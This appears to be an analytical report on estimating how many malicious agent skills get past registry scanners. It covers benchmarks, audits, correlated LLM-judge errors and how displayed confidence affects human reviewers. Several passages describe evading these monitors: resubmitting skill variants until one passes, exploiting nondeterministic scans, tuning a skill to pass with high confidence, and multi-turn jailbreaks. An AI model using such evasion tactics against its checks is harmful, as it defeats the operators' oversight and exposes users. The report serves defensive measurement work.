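*MalSkillBench* tested 12 configurations on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a different project despite the similar name, combined 13 public sources and kept three of them apart to test how well scanners cope with unfamiliar material. Truong-Le and colleagues also compared existing scanners with their own system. All three studies included Cisco's scanner:

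| Study | Language model | Condition | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | none | blocks on a high or critical finding | 63.9% | 12.0% |
| *MalSkillBench* | none | rules only | 64.4% | 9.6% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | none | blocks on any alert | 8.8% | 55.0% |
| *MaliciousSkillBench* | none | unfamiliar sources, main file only | 97.5% | 1.1% |
| Yang and colleagues | three models | blocks on a high or critical finding | 4.9–11.9% | 16.6–17.8% |
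| *MalSkillBench* | GPT-5.4-mini | rules and model | 7.3% | 36.6% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Qwen3 8B | scanner's own verdict | 15.0% | 66.7% |

Without a language model, one scanner's miss rate ranges from 8.8% to 97.5% across tests. Much of the difference comes from the blocking rule. In the test with the lowest miss rate, a single alert of any severity was enough to block a skill. The close agreement between the first two rows is weaker evidence than it appears, because Yang and colleagues took about a third of their malicious skills from *MalSkillBench*.

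The unfamiliar sources in *MaliciousSkillBench* contained 839 malicious and 545 harmless skills. Without its language model, SkillSpector caught none of the malicious skills. Another scanner, SkillFortify, caught 25.3% of them but also flagged half of the harmless ones. A text classifier the researchers trained on the other sources still caught 95.6%, but its false-alarm rate rose from 9.4% on familiar sources to 62.4% on these. The tests covered only the main instruction file and did not use the scanners' language models, so they probably understate what a complete scan would catch.

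The strongest configuration in *MalSkillBench* was Sentry's scanner with a language model, which missed 1.6% of threats and flagged 23.4% of harmless skills. VirusTotal flagged only four harmless skills but missed 78.4% of threats. On the 703 wild skills alone, it missed 12.1% and was among the best scanners in the study.

VirusTotal did well on the wild skills because 609 of them delivered malware, and it caught 99.3% of these. It caught only three of the 33 that stole credentials. Two accounts published 81% of the wild skills, so the high catch rate mostly reflects one kind of campaign. If attackers moved from malware to credential theft, VirusTotal would miss most of the new skills.

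In a test by Etteib and colleagues on other live skills, SkillSpector caught 20.0% of the 65 malicious ones and Cisco's scanner caught 15.4%. The researchers drew the sample from skills that their own pipelines had flagged, so the comparison favours their detector and provides little evidence about threats that all of the scanners missed.

### Miss rates of code scanners

Scanners for ordinary software look for accidental vulnerabilities rather than malicious code, but they also miss many of the flaws they look for. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (2026) tested Semgrep, a widely used rule-based scanner, on nearly 20,000 cases of C and C++ code. Semgrep flagged 46.5% of the vulnerable cases, missing the other 53.5%. It flagged slightly more, 47.9%, of the cases in which developers had already fixed the vulnerability.

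The likelihood ratio of a pass is 0.535 / 0.521, or about 1.03, so a pass gives almost no reason to think the code is safer. Limiting the test to Semgrep's security rules made little difference. The comparison is demanding because a fixed version often differs from the vulnerable one by only a few lines. Semgrep may be better at distinguishing vulnerable code from unrelated safe code.

Semgrep's F1 score rose from 0.42 in 2021 to 0.51 in 2025, but it didn't separate vulnerable from fixed code much better than chance in any year, because its catch rate and false-alarm rate rose and fell together. Its F1 score of 0.48 for the whole period also shouldn't be read as the share of vulnerabilities it found.

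Results for AI-based code scanning can leave out the miss rate. On its blog, Cisco reports a false-positive rate below 3% over more than 1.8 billion lines of code, with language models and human reviewers together checking each finding. A low false-positive rate is useful to the engineers who handle the findings, but a scanner could achieve it by reporting only the most obvious flaws. Measuring misses would require code with known vulnerabilities, or an independent search of the code that the scanner passed.

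### Attackers who can try again

Calibration measured on past items applies only to new items from the same source. It no longer applies when an attacker can test a skill before submitting it, because only versions that pass reach the registry.

Suppose each version of a malicious skill has a 7% chance of passing, which is skill-vetter's miss rate with Qwen3.6. If the versions were independent, the chance that at least one of n passes would be 1 − 0.93ⁿ, or 52% for ten versions and 90% for 32. Real versions are not independent. A scanner that recognises what they share may catch all of them, but an attacker who learns from each report may need far fewer attempts.

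The effect on a registry's passes can be large. The table uses skill-vetter's error rates and 10,000 skills, of which 100 are malicious:

| Malicious skills whose authors test until they pass | Malicious skills that pass | Share of passed skills that are malicious |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 0.075% |
| Half | about 54 | 0.57% |
| All | 100 | 1.07% |

If all attackers test their skills against the scanner in advance, a skill that passes is slightly more likely to be malicious than one that nobody has scanned, because the scanner now removes only harmless skills. A new test on the old samples would still give a miss rate of 7% and show no loss of calibration. An attacker can also keep adjusting a skill until it passes with "high" confidence, so the same problem can affect even the most confident passes.

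An attacker may not need to change a skill to get it past an unstable scanner. If each run has a 69% chance of flagging the skill, there is a 67% chance that at least one of three runs will pass it.

Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (June 2026) reported that the firm had bypassed several deployed skill scanners, and concluded that an attacker can keep trying against a fixed scanner until something passes. Repeated attempts also help attackers against language models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe from multi-turn* (2026), attacks on 15 commercial models succeeded in 2.2% to 64.9% of cases with a single prompt and 7.9% to 88.3% over several turns.

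An attacker can run an open-source scanner privately, so a registry that uses one may never see the versions that failed. If part of the review runs only on the registry's servers, the attacker has to submit each attempt there. The registry can then limit the number of attempts, compare a passing version with earlier rejected ones, and send it to a human reviewer if the harmful behaviour may still be present.

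## Estimating the miss rate from items that passed

Published miss rates come from skills that researchers already labelled. A registry has no such labels for the skills it passes, and its attackers may differ from those in the tests. To estimate its own miss rate, it has to look for threats among the skills it passed. It can audit a sample of them, plant known threats, or run a second scanner.

### Why flags and appeals don't reveal misses

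In the earlier example, skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 scans 10,000 skills, 100 of them malicious. Reviewers who check all 717 flags find 93 malicious skills and 624 harmless ones. If they wrongly uphold a flag, the publisher can appeal, so the registry learns a lot about its false alarms. But the only threats it knows of are the 93 the scanner caught, so the miss rate calculated from its records is zero. The seven threats the scanner missed are among 9,283 passes that nobody examined, and their publishers have no reason to appeal.

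Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that if only patients with a positive result get the definitive test, a study overestimates sensitivity, the medical term for recall. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives an invented example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer and doctors then take biopsies from some of them:

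| Scan result | Patients | Biopsies | Cancers found | Cancers if the biopsies are typical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | about 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But doctors biopsied three quarters of the patients with abnormal scans and only a tenth of those with normal ones. Scaling each group up to all its patients gives about 67 of 117 cancers detected, or 57%. This correction assumes that the 40 patients with normal scans who had a biopsy resemble the other 360. If doctors chose them because they looked ill, the scan's true detection rate is higher than 57%.

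Victims also report some misses to the registry. Their reports prove that misses exist, but they give only a minimum count and mostly cover threats that people notice. Victims will soon complain about a skill that wipes a disk, but they may never complain about one that quietly copies a password. A registry that treats every pass without a complaint as harmless is testing passes less strictly than flags. The radiology review describes the same practice in a study of lung scans, where only 57 of 131 patients with normal or near-normal results had the definitive test. The researchers judged the other 74 to be free of blood clots because none became evident later.

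### Auditing a random sample of passes

The most direct method is to have people thoroughly examine a random sample of passed items. If a share r of all passed items is harmful, the chance that a sample of n contains no harmful items is (1 − r)^n. This chance falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. An auditor who finds no harmful items in the sample can therefore say with 95% confidence that the harmful share is at most about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

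A clean audit of 1,000 passes puts the limit at 0.3%, or about 28 threats among the 9,283 passes. Since the scanner caught 93 threats, it may have missed up to 28 of 121, a miss rate of 23%. A registry could truthfully report that auditors found nothing wrong in 1,000 passed skills while nearly a quarter of its threats got through. The limits rise quickly if the audit finds anything:

| Threats found in 1,000 audited passes | Estimated threats in all 9,283 | Upper limit (95%) | Miss rate at that limit |
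|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 28 | 23% |
| 1 | 9 | 44 | 32% |
| 2 | 19 | 58 | 38% |
| 3 | 28 | 72 | 44% |

To bring the limit down to seven threats, the true number in this example, the rule of three requires about 4,000 clean audits. The rule ignores the share of passes sampled, and an exact calculation that includes it requires about 2,900. But with seven threats among the passes, a sample of 2,900 would contain two on average and has only a 7% chance of containing none.

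Audits are much better at showing that a scanner is poor than that it is good. ClawHub's static engine, run alone on the same 10,000 skills, would pass 93 threats. An audit of 1,000 of the skills it passed would find about nine of them, and the chance of finding none is below one in 10,000. A registry that can audit only a few hundred passed skills can still learn whether its scanner is missing most threats.

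Lawyers use the same method when software helps them search a large collection of documents for the ones relevant to a case. In an elusion test, they draw a random sample from the documents the software set aside and count how many are relevant. The resulting elusion rate is the same measure as the false omission rate, and it has the same weakness when relevant documents are rare. If 0.5% of 100,000 discarded documents are relevant, the search missed 500. Its recall is 95% if it found 9,500 relevant documents, but only 50% if it found 500.

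### Sampling more heavily where misses are likely

An operator often knows which passes deserve more suspicion, such as those where the scanner could not read some of the files, dismissed a serious finding, or changed its verdict between runs. Auditing more of these finds more threats for the same effort, but the estimate must then correct for the oversampling by counting each threat found as the number of skills it represents, which is 1 divided by its chance of selection.

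Suppose 1,000 of the 9,283 skills that passed look doubtful. The registry audits 600 of them and finds three threats, then audits 400 of the other 8,283 and finds none. Each of the three threats represents 1,000 / 600 skills, so the estimate is five missed threats. Treating the 1,000 audits as a simple random sample would give 28.

The estimate of five is sensitive to a single finding because few of the ordinary passes were audited. Finding no threats in a sample of 400 is still consistent with up to about 62 threats among the 8,283 ordinary passes, more than twice the limit from 1,000 audits spread evenly. One threat in that sample would have represented about 21 skills and raised the estimate from five to 26.

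The cancer example has the same problem. A sixth cancer among the 40 biopsies after a normal scan would have lowered the corrected sensitivity from 57% to 53%. Such corrections are unreliable "when there are few false negatives", as the full title of *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* states, and a good scanner produces few. The registry should therefore reserve a fair part of its audits for ordinary passes, and every pass must have some chance of selection.

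### Errors by the auditors

All these limits assume that auditors recognise every threat they examine. If they recognise only 80%, a clean audit of 1,000 passes is consistent with up to 35 threats rather than 28. If they use the same tools as the scanner and overlook the same skills, the audit may find nothing however many threats there are.

Auditors' false positives can distort the result even more, since nearly all skills that pass are harmless. If auditors wrongly call 0.5% of harmless skills malicious, they will report about five threats per 1,000 passed skills. Scaled up to the whole registry, that gives an estimate of 46 misses when there are only seven. Every threat an audit finds therefore needs a second, independent review.

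Such mistakes are common even in published research. Yang and colleagues re-examined 350 wild skills from two datasets whose original researchers had labelled them all malicious. They confirmed 243 as malicious, classed 53 as harmless, and found the other 54 either risky but not malicious or too unclear to judge. Part of the difference comes from their stricter definition of malice. A registry should settle its own definition before the audit, or two auditors may count different things.

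*Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, a review of statistical methods, warns that an imperfect reference test can bias estimates of accuracy. When auditors serve as the reference test, a registry can measure part of their error by mixing known threats into their queue and counting how many they recognise.

### Planting known threats

The same technique works on the scanner. The operator knows which items are malicious, so it can count the misses directly without estimating prevalence.

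Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems*, tested SkillVetBench on 78 ClawHub skills that they describe as confirmed malicious and 22 harmless ones. They tested the skills separately rather than adding them to a live queue. A language model read each skill and gave a verdict, and the researchers then ran some of the flagged skills in an isolated environment. The system flagged all 78 malicious skills and none of the harmless ones.

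By the rule of three, 78 catches out of 78 still allow a miss rate of up to 3.8%. The companion paper, *SkillVetBench* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026), uses a slightly stricter interval and puts the limit at about 5%. The limits for each kind of threat are much higher. The test included nine skills that plant false information in an agent's long-term memory, and catching all nine allows a miss rate of up to 28%. For the four skills that attack through outside software they install, the limit is 53%.

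The result also depends on what counts as a catch. Only six of the 78 skills received the verdict "malicious", and the other 72 were "suspicious". A registry that blocked only skills with a "malicious" verdict would have let those 72 through.

The share of skills flagged as vulnerable also ranged from 35% to 95%, depending on which of four language models was the judge. Even 95% is hard to reconcile with a perfect result. If it refers to all 100 skills, that judge flagged at least 17 of the 22 harmless ones, and if it refers to the 78 malicious skills, it missed about four. The companion paper also reports that 96% of flags were correct, but this would be 100% if there were no false alarms.

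According to the paper's counts, ClawHub's own ClawScan flagged 29 of the 78 skills and missed 49. These counts may understate how much ClawScan catches, because the researchers took their sample from the live registry, and ClawHub could already have removed threats that its review had caught. Some labels are also questionable. One skill the researchers discuss at length stores user input in the agent's memory without checking it. Yang and colleagues would probably class that as risky rather than malicious, unless there was evidence of intent.

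A planted test can't measure the miss rate for kinds of threat that it leaves out. Across the generated and wild skills in *MalSkillBench*, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of attacks in code but only 74.8% of those that relied on instructions to the agent. A test set with nine code attacks for every instruction attack would give it a miss rate of 3%, and the reverse mix would give 23%. *MaliciousSkillBench* found that its 13 public sources of malicious skills each cover a different range of attacks, so a good result on one source doesn't show that a validator would do well on the others. Skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 missed 7% of threats in one collection and about 71% in another.

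Operators can cover more kinds of threat by writing their own. *SkillsMetric* (2026) made 199 of its 266 malicious skills by inserting attacks into real harmless skills to keep the surrounding text realistic. The static scanner it tested caught 62% of the 266. But attacks made this way reflect what researchers could think of, and real attackers may hide theirs differently.

Planted threats also have to work. *MalSkillBench* ran each of its 3,757 generated skills with a real agent, and 543 (14%) did not carry out the intended attack. Failures were most common when the harmful instruction was hidden in comments or invisible characters, where only 62.5% worked. A scanner that passes a nonworking attack hasn't missed a threat, so a test that includes such attacks overstates the miss rate, especially for hidden instructions.

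Unlike a separate test, planting threats in the live queue also reveals crashes, size limits and mistakes in later steps of the review. The registry must prevent users from installing the planted skills. It should also avoid exact copies of published malware, because VirusTotal can recognise those by their fingerprints, and the test would then measure only how well VirusTotal looks up known files.

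### Running a second scanner

A second scanner can check every item the first one passed. If reviewers then check the items it flags, each threat they confirm is one the first scanner missed. The total is a minimum, because some threats may get past both.

In the example, the registry could run Cisco's scanner with Qwen3.6 on the 9,283 skills that skill-vetter passed. At the error rates Yang and colleagues measured, it would flag about 1,650 harmless skills and at most seven malicious ones. A random audit of the same number of skills would take as much work to review and find only about one malicious skill. How many of the seven Cisco's scanner finds depends on whether the two scanners miss the same skills.

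Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out the formula for errors that two models share. Applied to malicious skills, with miss rates m₁ and m₂, it is

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two scanners' misses. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the scanners always miss the same threats. For two scanners that each miss 10% of threats, the first term is 1% and the square root is 9%:

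| Correlation ρ | Threats that both miss | Share of one scanner's misses that the other catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

If the correlation is 0.5, an operator who multiplies the two miss rates and reports that 1% of threats get through is too low by a factor of 5.5, because the actual rate is 5.5%. The operator can't estimate the correlation from how often the scanners agree on ordinary traffic, because most of that agreement is about harmless skills. Estimating it requires labelled threats, which again means planting or audits. Running both scanners on the same planted threats gives the joint miss rate directly.

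### Disagreement among ClawHub's scanners

Koc and colleagues compared three scanners (VirusTotal, static analysis and SkillSpector) on their May 2026 snapshot of 67,453 ClawHub skills. Of the 35,600 skills flagged by at least one scanner, 81.9% were flagged by exactly one and just 468 by all three. Cohen's kappa was at most 0.082 for any pair, so no two scanners agreed much more often than they would by chance.

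Such low agreement might seem to mean that each scanner misses most of what the others catch. It may also mean that they look for different things. The table shows how often each scanner flagged skills with a given final verdict:

| Final verdict | Skills | VirusTotal | Static analysis | SkillSpector | No scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
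| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

SkillSpector gave 100 points to a skill that openly copies a user's meeting notes to local files, but the skill's final verdict was "clean". Both scanners could be right if VirusTotal found no malware in the skill, because SkillSpector's warning is about access to private notes.

Missing results may also explain some of the disagreement. One version of the paper states that 192 of the 206 malicious skills had no SkillSpector result at all, while another states that they had no SkillSpector issues. The comparison counts a missing result as "not flagged". If the first version is right, the 6.8% is weak evidence of how many malicious skills SkillSpector would have caught.

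The 72.8% is also not a reliable measure of VirusTotal's catch rate, because a language model issued the final verdicts after reading the scanners' results. A skill may have the verdict "malicious" because VirusTotal flagged it. Koc and colleagues warn of the same circularity for SkillSpector, which itself relies partly on a language model. Their results are good evidence that the scanners disagree, but they can't show which scanner is right.

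The 31,853 skills that no scanner flagged matter most for estimating the miss rate. The judge called 50 of them malicious based on other information, such as who had published them, and called 26,470 clean. Koc and colleagues propose a human review that concentrates on disputed and high-risk cases. That would improve the labels where scanners conflict, but estimating the miss rate also requires reviewing a random sample of the 26,470 skills that no scanner flagged and the judge called clean.

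### Why capture-recapture fails here

Biologists can estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, releasing them, and later making a second catch. If a tenth of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish. With n₁ fish in the first catch, n₂ in the second and k in both, the estimated total is n₁ × n₂ / k. Treating two scanners as two catches would give an estimate of how many threats both missed, but that estimate may be unreliable.

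The formula gives an absurdly high estimate on the ClawHub data. VirusTotal flagged 5,225 skills, static analysis flagged 4,434, and both flagged 586. The estimate is therefore 5,225 × 4,434 / 586, or about 39,500 threats, which is 59% of the registry. Pairing each of these scanners with SkillSpector gives even higher estimates of about 52,200 and 41,500.

The main reason is that some flagged skills are harmless, whereas every fish a biologist catches belongs to the population being counted. If two independent scanners each catch 80 of 100 threats, they would have 64 in common, and the formula would correctly give 100. If each also flags 1,000 of 9,900 harmless skills at random, each list grows to 1,080 skills, with about 165 in common, and the estimate rises to about 7,100.

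Even if reviewers first remove the false alarms from both lists, the formula still assumes that the scanners catch threats independently. If they specialise in different threats, the overlap is too small and the estimate is too high. The more dangerous error is an estimate that is too low, which happens when the scanners tend to miss the same threats. Suppose two scanners each miss 10 of 100 threats, and their misses have a correlation of 0.5. On average, both catch 85.5 of the threats, and together they catch 94.5. The formula estimates a total of 94.7, which implies that only about 0.2 threats escaped both scanners, when 5.5 did.

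More elaborate methods estimate each scanner's error rate from the pattern of agreement among several scanners, but they usually assume independent errors too. Gorbett and colleagues tried one of these, the Dawid–Skene method, to set an upper limit on the rate of shared errors. On a dataset of film reviews, the true rate exceeded that limit for most pairs of models.

Adding a third scanner doesn't solve the problem. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), a study of 67 models, points out that correlations between pairs can't determine how often three or more models all fail together. On a set of mathematics problems, all the models failed on the same 5.2% of questions, about 2.5 times the rate predicted from pairwise correlations. On a set of 130 science questions, there was no question that every model failed, but the true rate of joint failure could still be up to 3%.

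### Shared errors among language models

Many scanners now rely on language models, and models from different companies often make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one.

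Kohli converts k judges with this correlation, ρ, into an equivalent number of independent judges with the formula k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ). Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6. All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them. A registry that treats unanimous passes from nine models as nearly certain would be overconfident in the same way.

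Some of these items are ambiguous to people too, and the "right" answer is the one most of 100 human annotators chose. Kohli found that differences in difficulty explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall. Still, judging sentences is a different task from finding hidden malice, so the figure of 2.2 shouldn't be applied directly to skill scanners.

Other tests also found correlated errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the votes didn't show which one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors, so using better scanners may not make their errors more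 independent.

Instead of taking a majority vote, a security scanner can block a skill if any model flags it, but this causes more false alarms. In *MalSkillBench*, adding two tools to Sentry's scanner under this rule could raise its recall from 98.4% to 100%, but only by flagging 99.6% of harmless skills.

Choosing models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families on true and false claims, using small classifiers that read each model's internal activations. The correlation between errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. But with one type of classifier, the share of false claims that both models accepted was 9.8% for same-family pairs and still 8.9% for different-family pairs. With another type, it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. This is because, under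 the formula, correlation accounts for only about half of the shared errors, and the rest depends on how accurate each model is. An operator choosing a second scanner should therefore give more weight to its miss rate than to its maker.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to prove some shared errors without labels. They gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. On three datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that pairs of models jointly accepted were typically false, but contradictions proved an error for only 2% to 11%. In most of the remaining errors, at least one model consistently accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. A model that accepts a malicious skill's cover story would also answer consistently, so asking it the opposite question would not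 reveal the error.

To find threats that both scanners miss, auditors therefore have to examine skills that passed both. In the example with skill-vetter and Cisco's scanner, about 7,600 skills pass both. Even if auditors examined 1,000 of these at random and found no threats, up to 23 threats could remain.

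## Reporting a pass without giving false assurance

An operator who has estimated the miss rate still has to decide what to print beside a pass. The wording matters because a pass changes how carefully people check. In a trial with security analysts, those who saw a mistaken pass overlooked far more threats than those who saw no verdict, even though they had been given a correct accuracy figure.

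### Security analysts who saw a pass

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested Microsoft's AI agent with 167 security analysts. Each analyst sorted 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as possible phishing. One group of 52 worked without AI. Another group of 56 first read that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct, then saw its verdict on each email with a short reason. A third group got the emails in the agent's order but did not know about the agent.

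The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono added two false verdicts to every queue. One labeled a malicious email "not malicious" and gave a plausible reason. The other labeled a harmless email "malicious".

| Email and agent's verdict | Analysts' error | With the agent | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, wrongly passed | passed it | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless, rightly passed | flagged it | 14% | 35% |
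| Malicious, rightly flagged | passed it | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless, wrongly flagged | flagged it | 54% | 48% |

Only the differences in the first two rows were statistically significant. The analysts questioned the agent's warnings about as much as they would have questioned the emails anyway, but they accepted its passes much more readily.

The stated 95% was right for this test, since 19 of the 20 passes in each queue were correct. Analysts still missed threats the agent had wrongly passed 2.7 times as often as the control group did. Across those 20 emails, the agent's verdicts prevented about four false alarms and added 0.29 misses, so they did more good than harm only if a miss is less than about 14 times as bad as a false alarm. We can't tell from the trial how much of the effect came from the percentage, because the analysts also saw verdicts and reasons and got the emails in a different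 order from the control group.

Bono concludes that analysts gain little from reviewing the agent's passes, since they mostly agree with them. Skipping that review saves a lot of time, but analysts who saw the agent's false passes still caught 54% of those threats, which nobody would have caught if the agent had closed the cases by itself. The control group, which didn't see the agent's verdicts, caught 83%, so an operator who audits passes should hide the verdict from the auditors.

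There is little other evidence from security work. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, say that few studies have examined how such displays affect analysts' decisions. Their own results come from a simulation, which assumes that analysts who see uncorrected scores escalate only alerts scored at 70% or more. The literature table in *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a study of simulated phishing campaigns, summarises a 2021 experiment in which 865 people judged websites with the help of a phishing detector. People who relied on the detector more were better at avoiding phishing sites, so reliance is not harmful in itself.

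### Developers and language models that read reviews

Software developers also tend to focus on the code that an automated review comments on. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted quality problems in small programs and had 29 developers carry out 72 reviews. Developers who started from a review by GPT-4 kept 89% of the issues it raised and mostly commented on the same parts of the code. They found more minor issues than developers working unaided, but no more serious ones, and they saved no time. The planted problems concerned general code quality, so the result applies to security only by analogy.

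Language models that read another tool's results, as ClawHub's judge does, make a similar mistake. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, gave eleven model configurations C and C++ functions, along with notes from a program that analyses code. Some notes falsely stated that a missing safety check was present, and others that an existing check was missing.

The false assurances lowered the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. The false alarms never significantly lowered accuracy and often raised it, because the model searched for the check and found it.

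Instructions in the prompt did not reliably reduce this trust in assurances. Adding a separate checking step worked better. The model first checked each note against the code, then judged the function with the refuted notes in view. This raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points. A second model's gain was about half as large and could have been due to chance. A registry whose judge reads other scanners' results should check "no findings" at least as strictly as a warning.

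### Displayed confidence in other tasks

Experiments that vary only the confidence figure have been done outside security. In the first experiment in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), 126 people guessed which city a photo showed, saw an AI's suggestion with a confidence score, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its stated confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

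People accepted 28% of the wrong suggestions from the well-calibrated AI and 41% of those from the overconfident one. Their accuracy rose by 11.9 points with the well-calibrated AI, by 7.2 with the overconfident one and by 6.5 with the underconfident one. Only 26% of those who worked with the overconfident AI noticed that it was overconfident.

In a second experiment, the researchers told another 126 people that the AI's confidence was miscalibrated and gave them feedback on each practice answer. This time 74% recognised the overconfidence, but people also rejected more of the AI's correct advice, and their results did not improve overall. Warning people that a score is too high is therefore a poor substitute for correcting it.

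People can learn to discount a score if they find out each time whether it was right. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people spend 50 rounds judging whether an AI's answers were correct from its stated confidence alone. With an overconfident AI, people accepted 62% of wrong answers in the first ten rounds and 19% in the last ten. Someone who installs skills gets no such feedback, because a skill that quietly copies a password looks the same as a safe one.

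For one group, the AI was more likely to be wrong when its confidence was high, and 44% of that group failed to learn this pattern even with feedback. An attacker who adjusts a skill until it passes with "high" confidence could create the same pattern in a registry.

A displayed score also affects people's confidence in their own judgment. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people predicted strangers' incomes, first alone, then with an AI, then alone again. Their confidence in their own predictions moved towards the AI's stated confidence and stayed closer to it after the AI was gone. Their accuracy did not change. Feedback weakened the effect on confidence.

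Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard contrary evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Users develop the same kind of trust in a registry when nearly all its skills are harmless, since they may install hundreds before meeting a malicious one.

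People may also notice a problem and still act on the automated result. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports that radiology residents who had classified a case correctly changed the recommended treatment or follow-up to match a wrong AI estimate in 19.4% of cases.

Some studies found that showing confidence helped, or at least made people more careful:

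- In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer care, low displayed confidence reduced agreement with the AI and lengthened the time to a diagnosis. High confidence raised trust slightly.
- In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, accuracy in reading X-rays fell when people saw a heatmap of the AI's attention and rose again when they saw its diagnosis with a percentage. The diagnosis and the percentage appeared together, so either could explain the improvement.
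- *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reports better decisions when the researchers first calibrated the scores and then adjusted them for the way people distort probabilities.

Showing a confidence score doesn't help much when people and the AI find the same cases hard. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites an experiment in which people followed high-confidence advice more often than low-confidence advice. Their decisions didn't improve, because they also struggled with the cases the AI was unsure about.

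Calibrated scores are clearly better than miscalibrated ones, and a low score can prompt users to look more closely. But users rarely see a low score when a registry rates 87% of its skills "high", as ClawHub did, and the threats that matter most are the ones that passed with a high score.

### Public accuracy claims

Workado, a US company, advertised that its AI Content Detector could predict "with 98.3% accuracy" whether a person or an AI had written a text. The US Federal Trade Commission challenged this claim in 2025. According to its complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, students in Norway had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and the 98.3% came from their tests on academic text.

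Workado sold the detector mainly for marketing copy and other everyday writing but never tested it on such text. The students had tested it on non-academic text, where their best accuracy was 74.5% and the model caught only 53.2% of the AI-written text.

The FTC's announcement of the proposed order described 53% as the detector's accuracy rate on general-purpose content. In the complaint, this figure is the recall on AI-written text, not the share of all verdicts that were right. If both of the students' figures come from one evenly split test, the detector missed 47% of AI-written text but flagged only about 4% of human writing. A student accused of cheating needs the second figure and a publisher who relies on a "human" verdict needs the first, but neither can work out the figure they need from a rate labelled only "accuracy".

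The FTC approved the final order against Workado on 28 August 2025, according to *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*, a summary by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. As the FTC describes the order, Workado may make claims about how well a detector works only if they are not misleading and the company has competent and reliable evidence for them when it makes them. Workado must also keep that evidence, notify eligible customers and file compliance reports.

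These terms don't require a particular measure. If 1% of skills are malicious, a scanner that passes everything is 99% accurate, and its seller would have solid evidence for that figure. A regulator could still call the claim misleading, but buyers are better protected if they ask for the miss rate, the false-alarm rate and the kinds of items tested.

Article 15 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online services that use automated moderation to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" in their regular transparency reports, along with the purposes of the automation and any safeguards. Article 42 requires very large platforms to break these indicators down by official EU language. Neither article gives a formula, so the value of a published figure depends on how the service calculates it.

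Suppose a platform automatically removes 100,000 posts, users appeal 4,000 of the removals, and the platform restores 1,000 posts. It could divide 1,000 by 100,000 and publish an error rate of 1%. This rate includes only mistaken removals that users successfully appealed. If all other removals were right, the platform removed 99,000 harmful posts. If it also left 297,000 harmful posts online, its miss rate would be 75%, and the published error rate would still be 1%.

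The Act also lets people who reported a post complain if the platform leaves it up. Counting the complaints that succeed would reveal some misses, but none among posts that nobody reported. To cover misses in its indicator, a platform would have to review a random sample of the posts its validator had passed.

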